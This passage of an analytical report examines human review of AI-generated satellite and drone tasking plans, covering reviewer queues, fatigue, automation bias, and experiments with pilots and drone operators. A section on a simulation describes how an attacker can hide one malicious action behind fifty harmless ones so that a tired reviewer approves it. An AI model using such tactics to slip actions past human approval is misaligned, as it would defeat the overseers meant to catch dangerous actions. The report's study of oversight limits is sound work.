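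Scolese did call for human scrutiny, saying the agency must be able to look inside the "black box", verify that a model's outputs are correct and understand how it reached them. The NRO has also promised rigorous testing, continuous monitoring and clear documentation. These controls are sensible and could catch a systematic fault that no one would spot in a single plan, but they do not require a person to approve each schedule. A well-tested model can still waste a satellite pass because of an out-of-date report.

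### Chinese research on satellite agents

Chinese researchers are also trying to use language models to run satellite surveillance. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026, *South China Morning Post*) reports on the Air Target Agent System, which aerospace researchers unveiled in April. The system combines large language models with agents that break a complex task into steps, select algorithms, coordinate the work and recover from failures without human help.

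The article's headline on the newspaper's site says the system will "automate satellite targeting and surveillance", but most of the functions described in the article analyse images that a satellite has already taken. Choosing an algorithm to find aircraft in a picture does not determine where the satellite points next. The article says the system can act on its conclusions, which might eventually include requesting another image, but it does not clearly describe the software commanding a satellite.

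A person presumably still gives the system its task, and the agents manage the steps that follow. The article describes no approval gate between those steps. Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the team would explore deployment in "larger-scale, real application scenarios", so the system is a research prototype and weak evidence of how the Chinese armed forces task satellites today.

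Another Chinese project, described in the Beijing Institute of Technology paper *From Commands to Cognition*, comes closer to sensor tasking. It would put a language-model agent on a satellite to decide how to monitor radio signals. In one 94-minute orbit, the satellite may pass over crowded cities, where it needs precise detection, and quiet oceans, where lighter sensing would save battery power. Existing onboard schedulers can only switch between preset modes and cannot reason about whether a task is feasible or what an ambiguous instruction from the ground means.

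If an agent resolved ambiguities in orbit, an operator might be unable to approve each choice in time, because the satellite could be out of contact with the ground or fly past the signal before anyone answered. The operator could instead approve limits beforehand, such as a minimum battery level or a list of permitted signals, and check the agent's choices at the next contact.

### A three-day air plan, drafted in minutes

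The most detailed public account of what people would still approve concerns aircraft. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examine how AI might speed up the joint air tasking cycle, the American process for planning a day of military flights. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The paper takes the Maven Smart System as its model, AI software that American headquarters use mainly for targeting.

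Planning takes 72 hours and ends in an air tasking order, which lists the missions for a 24-hour period. The order mostly organises strikes, but it also covers reconnaissance flights and sets when and where supporting aircraft will provide ISR, so changing a strike can also move a sensor. Under the CSET proposal, software and people would divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Hours before flights begin | Software's role | People's role |
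|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 72–60 | Outside the study | Set the commander's aims |
| Target list | 60–36 | Keep target data current in one shared system | Nominate and rank targets |
| Weapons | 48–18, together with allocation | Gather data on weapons, aircraft and crews | Choose weapons and plan missions |
| Allocation | 48–18, together with weapons | Draft the full schedule | Review the schedule and request changes |
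| Orders | 18–12 | Write the detailed orders | Review and approve the orders |

Allocation is the stage most like sensor tasking, since it assigns a limited number of aircraft to a long list of missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that it now takes 12 to 18 hours, based on a 2005 Air Force dissertation. They expect software to produce a schedule in minutes, and the whole stage, including human review and revisions, to take perhaps a few hours. Human review would then take up nearly all of the remaining time, so a commander who wanted to go faster could do little except shorten the review.

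Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time a complex judgment needs. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence, and suggest that officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done so. In a companion study of ammunition deliveries, which does not propose a minimum review time, they note that planners could use the time they save to respond faster or to review more closely. Air planners would have the same choice.

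Late changes would be especially hard to review. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flights, partly because one new mission can force changes throughout the schedule. An aircraft moved to the new target leaves a gap elsewhere, and its tanker and escorts may have to move too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that people can work through these effects in time only in the simplest cases. Software could do it and offer several options, but the officer choosing among them could not check the calculations by hand. The officer could still ask which missions each option drops and whether the new target is worth losing them.

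The approver's outside knowledge would also matter, so where they work can matter as much as how long they spend on the plan. In one of the study's examples, a target requires four missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. If nobody has entered the pilots' qualifications, the software cannot tell whether they may fly the mission. A reviewer at headquarters who sees the same incomplete data will probably approve the plan, whereas someone at the squadron might reject it immediately.

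In the present system, staff often build the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters may hold different versions. If someone moves a site to the no-strike list but another office keeps using an old copy, aircraft could bomb the site even after several human approvals. A shared system could prevent that error even if people reviewed its schedules less thoroughly than they review today's.

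The time savings are projections because nobody has built the proposed system. An older Air Force program already generates the final orders once planners have decided on the schedule. The Air Force has added newer digital tools, some using AI, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none in open sources that appears to manage the whole cycle. They think the main obstacle is access to data scattered across individual units, not the scheduling software.

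### No public override rates

No armed force or intelligence agency appears to have published an override rate for AI-planned sensor tasking. There also seems to be no public figure for how long reviewers spend on real sensor plans, and no public audit of how many bad plans they catch. The closest figure to a review time is CSET's forecast of a "few hours" for air planning.

Classified figures may exist. The NRO would have good reason to hide which targets its operators added or dropped, since an adversary could use that information to find gaps in coverage. A yearly percentage that left out targets and satellites would reveal much less, and congressional committees could examine the details in private.

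Without such figures, the public record shows what officials wanted and how they justified it, but not whether reviewers catch errors. The officials also had reasons to stress the limits of human operators. Scolese was asking contractors for help when he described the large volume of satellite data, and Mason was seeking confirmation to an agency already committed to automation. Their account of the workload may well be right, but they gave it in support of a policy, and it doesn't measure how well human operators perform.

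Even a published override rate could mislead without a clear definition. Suppose a planner issues 10,000 taskings in a day, and operators open 200 of them and change 10. The override rate is 5% of reviewed taskings but only 0.1% of all taskings. Operators can also overrule a planner indirectly, by raising a target's priority until the schedule changes, and a log that counts only rejected proposals would miss this.

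A system like Oversight may not present individual proposals to reject, so an override rate would mean little. More useful figures would include how many tracks the software lost or attached to the wrong object, how long a person took to notice, and how often the correction arrived in time to recover the target.

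## How much time approval takes and how many approvals one person can give

No review times are public, so this section uses a simulation of MACHINA to show how long a sensor plan can wait before it becomes useless, and simple queueing arithmetic to show how quickly one reviewer can fall behind.

### Ten launches

In 2025, Harris and colleagues connected the working MACHINA software to simulated telescopes and ran it ten times against an uncatalogued object. They modelled the object on a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon. In each run it appeared in low orbit and climbed towards geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. They gave MACHINA some noisy first observations, and it calculated a rough orbit and began scheduling telescopes to find the object again.

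MACHINA's runs lasted between about 7 and 13 hours and used one to six telescopes. It scheduled an average of 62 collections per run, or about one every ten minutes, and each collection produced ten images. The first came after 8.36 minutes on average. Nobody had to approve anything, so these timings can serve as a baseline for measuring how much time an approval gate would add.

A first orbit estimate becomes outdated quickly, because a small error in speed grows into a large error in position. Harris and colleagues measure this with the "local shelf life", the time during which the telescope that made the first observations could still find the object. They run the estimated orbit and the true orbit forward together and track θ, the angle between the two positions as seen from that telescope. The shelf life ends when the angle first exceeds half a degree:

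t* = min { t : θ(t) > 0.5° }

By then the object has left the field of view, which is about one degree across. The calculation needs the true orbit, so it works only in simulation or in hindsight.

| Run | Telescopes | Local shelf life (minutes) | Minutes left after a first look at 8.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10.19 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 4 | 14.51 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 15.40 | 7.04 |
| 7 | 2 | 25.75 | 17.39 |
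| 10 | 2 | 30.69 | 22.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 47.53 | 39.17 |
| 8 | 3 | 47.53 | 39.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 55.32 | 46.96 |
| 4 | 6 | 179.41 | 171.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 627.75 | 619.39 |

Run 1 ended after about eight hours, before its shelf life had expired. Runs 2 and 8 have identical values despite different orbits and sites, which may be a copying error. Telescopes at other sites could rarely use the first estimate, so the original telescope was usually the only one that could find the object.

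### What a delay costs

If review time is added to the 8.36 minutes, a 2-minute review would delay the first look to 10.36 minutes, which is too late in one of the ten runs. With a 10-minute review, the first look would come too late in three runs, and with a 30-minute review, in five. If the request waited a full day for the next planning cycle, the first look would come too late in all ten.

This is a simplification because it applies an average to every run. The first collection may have come after three minutes in one run and 20 in another. If the first collection came late and the shelf life was short, the telescope could have lost the object even with no time spent on review.

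The example also assumes that nothing useful happens during the review, but a telescope may need that time to finish another task or wait for the target to rise above the horizon. If MACHINA displayed its plan one minute after detection and the telescope could not observe the target until 8.36 minutes after detection, the reviewer would have more than seven minutes to decide without delaying the observation. Showing the plan early could therefore help more than hurrying the reviewer.

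Harris and colleagues advise re-tasking within ten minutes of the first detection. If the full 8.36 minutes pass before anyone sees the plan, that leaves 98 seconds for review.

### One reviewer's queue

Seven minutes may be plenty for one request, but the reviewer may have others to deal with first. Utilisation is the fraction of the reviewer's time that approvals take up. It equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average review time s:

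ρ = λ · s

If ρ reaches 1, requests arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can decide them, and the backlog keeps growing. Below 1, the mean time from request to decision, including the review itself, is

W = s / (1 − ρ)

This formula assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that one person reviews them in order of arrival, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to level off.

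Each climbing object in the simulation generated 62 collections in roughly ten hours, or about 6.2 an hour. The next table assumes that a person approves every collection and takes 60 seconds on average, which is an invented figure. The last column gives the share of decisions that would take longer than 8.36 minutes. Under the same assumptions, that share is e^(−8.36(1 − ρ)/s), with s in minutes.

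| Objects | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision | Decisions later than 8.36 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 1.4 minutes | under 1% |
| 5 | 52% | 2.1 minutes | 2% |
| 7 | 72% | 3.6 minutes | 10% |
| 8 | 83% | 5.8 minutes | 23% |
| 9 | 93% | 14.3 minutes | 56% |
| 10 | 103% | keeps growing | nearly all, eventually |

Adding a ninth object more than doubles the delay, even though each review still takes a minute and the reviewer is idle 7% of the time. With nine objects, more than half the decisions would come too late for a telescope slot 8.36 minutes away, even if the reviewer saw every plan immediately. Those observations would be late or lost under management by consent, and would go ahead without review under management by exception.

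These figures are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because the load is so close to the limit. The ten runs actually averaged 10.3 hours, which would put nine objects at 90% utilisation and cut the mean delay to about ten minutes. A queue that starts empty also takes many hours to reach its long-run average at this load, so the delay over a single run would be shorter. If every review took exactly 60 seconds, the mean delay at 93% utilisation would be 7.6 minutes.

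Waits grow longer when review times vary more, even if the average review time stays the same. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies this standard queueing result to human review of AI output. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take 30 seconds to review, while the twentieth takes ten and a half minutes because something looks wrong. The average is still one minute, but if the reviewer is busy 93% of the time, the mean time to a decision rises to about 39 minutes. A manager who wanted a faster queue would be tempted to discourage those long reviews.

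Bursts of requests cause delays even when the average load is low. If nine objects appear at once, the ninth request waits eight minutes before the reviewer opens it. Starting with the object whose orbit estimate will go out of date soonest would help, but MACHINA's first orbit estimates came without any measure of their uncertainty, so the reviewer would have no direct way to tell whether an estimate would last ten minutes or ten hours.

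### People under load

The formulas also assume that reviewers turn to the next request as soon as they finish the last one. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that much of the delay arose because people did not notice that a drone was waiting. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Helping a drone took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone queued behind another waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem the operator had overlooked waited 263.7 seconds.

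Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to correct a simple estimate of how many drones one person can control. The original estimate divides the time a drone can safely go unattended by the time it takes to help it, then adds one. If a drone can go ten minutes unattended and needs two minutes of help, one person can control six drones. Adding three minutes of waiting to the two minutes of help lowers the estimate to three.

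Based on the experiment's own figures, counting the waits reduced estimated capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest reduction was in the version with management by exception, where the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Helping a drone also differs from approving a telescope's next target. An alert for each new request might prevent some of the waits that occur when a reviewer overlooks one. If an approval did take 81.5 seconds, eight climbing objects, rather than ten, would be enough to overload one reviewer.

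In a larger experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010, *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*) found that the busier participants were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Adding this relationship to a computer model made its predictions more accurate. A basic queueing formula that leaves it out will probably underestimate delays when the reviewer is busiest.

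Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 60 seconds per approval, a 70% ceiling would limit one reviewer to six climbing objects, three fewer than the simple queue can theoretically handle.

Reviewers can reduce delays by spending less time on each request. With nine objects, cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 30 would halve utilisation to 47% and reduce the mean delay to less than a minute. Logged response times would improve greatly whether or not the reviewer was still catching faults.

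How much accuracy a shorter review loses depends on the task. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) models the chance of a correct yes-or-no decision as an S-shaped function of the time spent. Extra seconds help little at first, then a great deal, then little again. If most of the gain in accuracy comes between 30 and 60 seconds, cutting a 60-second review in half would lose most of that gain. Items such as camera feeds also lose value while they wait for review, so even a conscientious operator has a reason to hurry.

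Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is tired or careless. In their model, time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a rational reviewer in a crowded queue checks only the items that look riskiest. When they made risky items more common, the threshold for checking one rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. These figures depend on the parameters they chose. The same thing could easily happen in a military crisis, when requests are more numerous and harder to judge.

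Fatigue could make a person's approvals less reliable late in a shift. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person reviewing 125 actions, such as deleting files, proposed by AI software agents. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and steadily less reliable after that. When every action was sent for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. This result follows from the assumed decline, so it shows what fatigue could do but not how quickly real people tire.

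Turan's simulation also suggests a way to attack an approval gate. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review. The tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. A country that wanted to hide one satellite manoeuvre might similarly move several other satellites first, so that the important manoeuvre reached the reviewer last.

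### A thousand targets

The staffing arithmetic for a large network is simple. Take 1,000 targets, the number DARPA wants its satellites to follow, and suppose that software re-tasks a sensor for each one every ten minutes. That produces 100 approvals a minute. At 20 seconds each, they would fully occupy 33.3 people. Keeping everyone at 70% utilisation requires

33.3 / 0.7 ≈ 48 reviewers

on duty at any moment. Covering every hour of the week would take about 200 people working 40 hours each, before leave and training. If each approval took 60 seconds, the number on duty would rise to 143.

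The ten-minute interval and the 20 seconds are both invented figures. Twenty seconds may be enough to check that a target, a sensor and a time match, but it leaves little chance to consider what the sensor would otherwise observe.

The main objections to so large a team are its cost and the quality of attention people can give to thousands of nearly identical requests. Delay would be a smaller problem. If 36 people shared one queue and were each busy 93% of the time, the average wait before a review began would be only a few seconds, because somebody would nearly always be about to finish. With a single reviewer who was equally busy, the average wait would be more than 13 times the length of a review.

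### More reviewers, or larger batches

In the nine-object example, a second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the mean time to a decision from 14.3 minutes to 1.3. The gain would disappear if both people had to approve every request, since each would again be busy 93% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers never need to talk to each other. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) compared individuals with teams of experienced military drone operators watching vehicles enter and leave a building. Three people sharing three drones missed 1% of entries and exits, compared with 3% for one person who had extra software tools. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the individual. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the individual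 took three and a half. Teams of four talked constantly and spent a long time coordinating.

These groups were small, and approval requests are easier to divide among reviewers than a shared view of a building. Still, a reviewer who changes a telescope's plan may undo what a colleague has just approved. A larger staff might miss fewer faults but still respond slowly at the start of a crisis, when the most short-lived requests are expiring.

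Better screens may save time without adding staff or making review less careful. In another of the studies by Porat and colleagues, five operators monitored the technical health of five simulated drones. Checking one drone against a paper list took five minutes. After the researchers displayed all the drones together and marked abnormal values, the check took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults earlier. An approval screen could mark an old orbit estimate or a target that the new plan drops.

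Batching requests saves time if the reviewer can reuse what they learn from one request when judging the next. Suppose the reviewer spends 40 of the 60 seconds understanding the general situation and 20 on the request itself. Five requests reviewed together would then take 140 seconds instead of 300. For nine objects, utilisation would fall from 93% to 43%. Each batch would take about four minutes to collect, and the mean time to a decision would fall from 14.3 minutes to roughly five. If the nine objects have little in common, though, the reviewer may still have to spend most of those 40 seconds on each one.

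Batching by object makes the requests more closely related but takes much longer. One climbing object produces a request about every ten minutes, so the first of five would wait about 40 minutes for the last, which is longer than half of the shelf lives in the simulation. MACHINA could instead propose the next five looks at once. But the earlier looks are supposed to improve the orbit estimate used to plan the later ones, so the reviewer would be approving a plan that the software should soon rewrite. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which rapid re-planning overloaded operators and worsened overall results.

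An organisation can also limit how many approvals each person gives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers the review of AI output in high-stakes fields, proposes plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and keeping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and recording how long requests wait and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches. Supervisors can estimate the average delay by dividing the number of requests waiting or under review by the rate of decisions. With 13 such requests and 56 decisions an hour, the delay is about 14 minutes.

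Limiting how many approvals one person gives protects the quality of each review, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the requests above the limit. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests rationing submissions or accepting a growing backlog. A backlog may be less tolerable here than for paperwork, because an observation request may expire while it waits.

### A valid schedule that produced no data

In all ten MACHINA runs, the telescopes produced no usable observations while the object was in low orbit. The schedules met every constraint the software checked, and the simulated images showed the object in the field of view.

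Exposure time was the problem because this object moved faster than a typical satellite in low orbit and the telescopes followed it. A short exposure could leave the object too faint to detect, while a long one smeared the stars across the image until they ran off the edge. Harris and colleagues estimate that the right exposure may have to be accurate to hundredths of a second and would change as the object climbed. Without star positions, MACHINA could not measure the object's position, and it never had enough information to predict a close approach to another satellite.

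A person approving the schedule would probably have missed this, because nothing in an ordinary request would have looked wrong. A specialist in optical tracking might have questioned it if the screen had also shown the exposure time and the object's speed across the sky. But Harris and colleagues, who knew the system far better than most approvers would, wrote that they had not expected the result at first. Approving 62 collections at a minute each would have taken about an hour and probably would not have revealed the fault.

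The failure also limits what the delay example can show. Shelf life measures whether a telescope could still have pointed at the object, but these runs produced no usable measurements in low orbit, so a late approval would not have lost any. A network with radar, which Harris and colleagues recommend for fast objects at that height, could have lost more measurements from the same delay.

A reviewer who could see the results as well as the plans would have had a better chance of noticing the problem. After two or three collections with no recognisable stars, the reviewer could have seen the pattern without special knowledge of optics and asked for a different exposure or another kind of sensor. But the simulated network had no radar, so rejecting the remaining telescope requests would not have produced an observation either.

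## Experiments on approving machine-made plans

The exposure problem in the MACHINA simulation was unusually hard to spot, but experiments with pilots show that trained people also approve faulty plans on equipment they know well. In other experiments, people working with a planner considerably improved a surveillance plan, but prompting them too often to review new plans made the results worse.

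### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed a response to each instruction, which the pilot could allow or refuse. Every scenario contained a conflict that should have made the pilot step in. The pilots often failed to notice it, especially when they were short of time, and let the automation go ahead.

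The scenarios contained two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself asks for incompatible things. A controller might tell a crew to descend steeply and slow down at once, which an airliner may be unable to do. In an implementation conflict, the clearance makes sense but the automation would carry it out badly. It might accept a new altitude, for instance, and also delete a speed limit that the pilot had entered earlier. (Both examples are invented.)

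Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Pilots can find a goal conflict by comparing the parts of an instruction with each other and with what the aircraft can do, but to find an implementation conflict they must predict what the automation will do and then notice that it is about to do something else. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and spoken comments that the pilots had trouble making such predictions and that the automation gave them poor feedback.

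Reviewers of telescope schedules can also catch an impossible request more easily than a side effect of a reasonable one. If someone asks one telescope to watch two satellites continuously on opposite sides of the sky, an experienced collection manager will probably send the request back. But if someone asks for one extra look at a satellite, the scheduler might make room by cancelling a search for lost debris. The request is reasonable and the extra look appears in the schedule, so a reviewer will notice the cancelled search only if they suspect a side effect and check for it, or if the screen lists every change.

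Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to pilots missing conflicts. Pilots who trusted the controller may have assumed that the clearance was sound. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, but pilots who distrust a system may use it less and so know less about how it behaves. If so, telling reviewers to be more sceptical will achieve little unless they also learn what the planner tends to do.

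Every scenario contained a conflict, which made the pilots' job easier than that of a sensor reviewer, who may see hundreds of sound plans between two bad ones. But the pilots had to fly the aircraft at the same time, which made their job harder.

### One operator, four vehicles

A series of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) resembled sensor tasking more closely. One person supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy any that were hostile.

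In the system described by Cummings, How and colleagues in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, software proposed a list of tasks, such as searching an area or revisiting a known target. The vehicles received the list only after the operator approved it, then divided the tasks by bidding. Each vehicle calculated how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. The vehicles could later swap tasks without the operator's approval, so the operator approved the tasks but not which vehicle would do each one.

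The approval screen showed three coloured shapes representing the current plan, the proposed plan and an editable working copy. A fuller shape meant the vehicles would search more ground or complete more tasks. The operator could drag a task the planner had omitted into the working copy. The software then tried to fit the task in, but rejected it if the vehicles lacked the time or fuel, or if more important tasks took precedence.

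This was a favourable setting for human review. Operators could see what a plan omitted, and if they rejected it or took too long, the vehicles continued with the last approved plan. A telescope waiting for permission to follow a climbing object has no such fallback. Even in this setting, the shapes measured each plan using the planner's own estimates, so a plan based on wrong target locations could still produce a full shape.

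### How often to ask

The planner could produce a new schedule about every ten seconds, far too often for anyone to review each one properly. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested slower rates. Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute sessions, in which a green button and a tone announced a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times a session. Participants could also open the comparison screen whenever they liked.

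Rapid replanning raised workload and worsened overall system performance. About 35% of participants said in surveys that the planner frustrated them.

Only nine of the 31 operators reliably looked at new plans when prompted. The researchers called them "consenters", but they consented only to the timing of the reviews and changed about 30% of the plans they saw. The other 22 ignored some or nearly all of the prompts, and as a group they performed significantly worse. Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators who ignored the prompts and often started replans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

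This is evidence against the assumption that more intervention produces better results. The best operators intervened often, but they did so when the planner had produced something new. The experiment cannot show that cooperation caused their success, because participants chose whether to cooperate. The nine played more video games than average, which could have made them more willing to follow the prompts and better at the mission. None of them had military experience, and the participants who did tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles.

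### What the person added

To find out how much these nine people contributed, Cummings and colleagues compared them with an operator told to accept everything. This operator ran 27 trials, nine at each prompting interval, opened every new plan when asked, and never changed one.

| Measure | Nine cooperative operators compared with automatic acceptance |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
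| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The people helped most with searching. The planner looked only four waypoints ahead, because the computing needed grows exponentially with the length of the path, so it could neglect remote areas. A person could look at the whole map, guess where a target might be hiding and send a vehicle there. Tracking depended more on quick calculation, and the planner already kept track of its targets 79% to 99% of the time. By analogy, an analyst might add a lot to the search for a satellite that has just manoeuvred but very little to routine catalogue upkeep.

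The result probably overstates what an average operator would add, because it compares the nine best performers with one person following a script. It also combines two kinds of help, since the nine edited the proposed plans and created their own search tasks, while the scripted operator did neither. Some of the 50% gain therefore came from giving the planner better goals, which a person could do without approving every plan. With only nine people in the group, a modest effect on tracking could have gone undetected.

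The scripted operator also met the system's approval requirement. A person opened each plan and accepted it, usually in under half a second. An auditor who checked only whether a human had approved every plan would have found nothing wrong.

The timing of approvals affected what the vehicles did, even when approval was automatic. When the scripted operator approved plans less often, the vehicles searched more ground. They searched when they had no other tasks, and Cummings and colleagues suggest that they had more time free because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approval. A command that slowed its approvals might similarly shift its sensors from known targets to open-ended searching without anyone deciding to.

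### Letting operators set the pace

If prompting everyone at a fixed rate overloads some operators and bores others, they could choose their own rate. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) tested a dial that let operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 each completed three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions.

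| Starting interval | Median of operators' average settings | Median final setting | Operators who never changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | 68.5 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The two columns of medians exclude sessions in which the operator had turned the prompts off. Most operators stayed near their starting setting, even when it was a poor one. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time when sessions began at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when sessions began at 45 seconds. The default setting may therefore largely determine reviewers' pace even in a programme that lets them choose it.

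The dial did help with workload. Faster prompting had kept operators busier when the intervals were fixed, but with the dial, neither the share of time they were busy nor their own workload ratings differed significantly between the three starting points. However, Clare and colleagues found no overall improvement in performance from adding the dial.

It is not clear why the 30-second starting interval did so much harm. On average, operators opened the comparison screen about equally often whatever their starting interval, so reviewing more plans does not explain the difference. Frequent alerts may have interrupted other work even when people ignored them. The average interval that operators chose had no significant correlation with any measure of performance, so it is hard to recommend an ideal rate from these data.

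The best rate may also depend on the aim. Maere and Clare (2010) reported that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking in an earlier conference paper on adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. A commander who mainly wanted to keep custody of known targets would prefer fewer new plans than one who wanted to strike quickly.

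The 2012 experiment supports the 2010 finding that fast prompting can hurt performance, but it is not an independent replication. Both came from the same laboratory and used the same simulation, and 16 of the 29 participants had taken part in an earlier experiment with it.

### High scores and serious mistakes

The MIT researchers measured how much ground the vehicles searched and how many targets they found, tracked and destroyed, but not how many bad plans the operators caught, which matters because a team can do well on the mission as a whole and still make a disastrous mistake.

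In the four-drone experiment behind Cummings and Mitchell's capacity estimates, management by exception gave the best performance on several measures but also led to more incidents in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. A comparison based only on the performance scores would therefore have favoured the version with the worst errors. The groups of three were too small to establish how much riskier management by exception is.

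The 30% override rate of MIT's cooperative operators doesn't show whether they changed the right plans. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed and two reviewers each change 30 of the 100. The first changes 18 flawed plans and 12 sound ones. The second picks plans at random and changes 6 flawed ones and 24 sound ones. The first reviewer lets 2 flawed plans through, while the second lets 14 through.

Planting faults in the plans would distinguish the two reviewers, but testing with realistically rare faults takes many hours. If one plan in 50 is flawed and each review takes a minute, a reviewer will see about five flawed plans in four hours without a break. Twenty reviewers would see 96. If they caught 80% of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about eight percentage points, and wider if some reviewers were much better than others. Researchers can save time by making faults common,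 as Olson and Sarter did, but people who see a fault every few minutes may stay more alert than they would on an ordinary shift.

### Does explaining the plan help?

Pilots missed implementation conflicts partly because they could not predict what the automation would do. Showing them its intentions and reasoning might have helped.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested how a software agent's transparency affected people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For every mission, the agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency, which differed in how much the agent disclosed about its plans and reasoning. The experiment was part of a U.S. Army research effort on controlling mixed teams of vehicles. Together, the Army's experiments suggest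 that greater transparency made people significantly better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

Both parts of that result matter because an explanation that only made people more suspicious would lead them to reject more good plans as well as more bad ones, while one that only made them more confident would lead them to accept more of both.

An explanation is most useful when it reveals an assumption that the reviewer can check. A reviewer who reads "Sensor B is free" and knows that sensor B broke down this morning has a reason to object. An explanation will not help much if the planner has confused two satellites, because it will give sensible reasons for following the wrong one. The reviewer would need to see the evidence for the satellite's identity, such as how long it went unobserved.

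Offering a backup plan may help by making it easier for the reviewer to reject the first choice, but the two plans have to differ in a way that matters. If both rely on the same outdated orbit estimate, choosing between them will not correct the error.

Reading also takes time. In the earlier example of nine climbing objects and 60-second reviews, ten extra seconds per request would leave one reviewer with more work than they could finish. A short list of the plan's assumptions, the targets it drops and the changes since the last version might provide much of the benefit in less time.

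### From pilots and students to sensor operators

The pilots resemble sensor operators in their training and in their experience with a particular machine. They had difficulty predicting what automation would do with a reasonable request. People using telescope schedulers should have the same difficulty, perhaps more so, since a scheduler can rearrange hundreds of observations to fit in one more. The pilots' error rate is harder to apply to sensor operators, because the Boeing 757 entered service in 1983 and a modern approval screen could give much better feedback than its cockpit did.

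MIT's participants did a more relevant task but had less experience. Training for the 2010 experiment took about half an hour. The participants in 2012 were 24 years old on average, and about a third had some military background, counting officer training at university. Professionals would know more about real targets and might spot a bad plan sooner. They might also resist the planner more, if they share the attitudes of the participants with military experience.

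The sessions lasted only 10 or 15 minutes, so they cannot show how people perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. Participants also had to identify targets, answer messages and approve weapon launches, so a reviewer with no other duties might handle more frequent prompts. The nine cooperative operators were busy only 44% of the time on average, which suggests that they had some spare capacity.

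The largest gap is scale. With four vehicles on one map, an operator could form their own idea of where to search, and most of the human advantage in these experiments came from that. Someone reviewing a plan for hundreds of sensors and thousands of objects could not keep track of everything, and might do better if they were responsible for one region of the sky or one group of targets. The simulated targets also followed fixed routes and did not react to being watched. Against an adversary who uses decoys, a person might add more than they did at MIT by recognising them, or less if the decoys fooled them too.

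## Experiments on automation bias and its remedies

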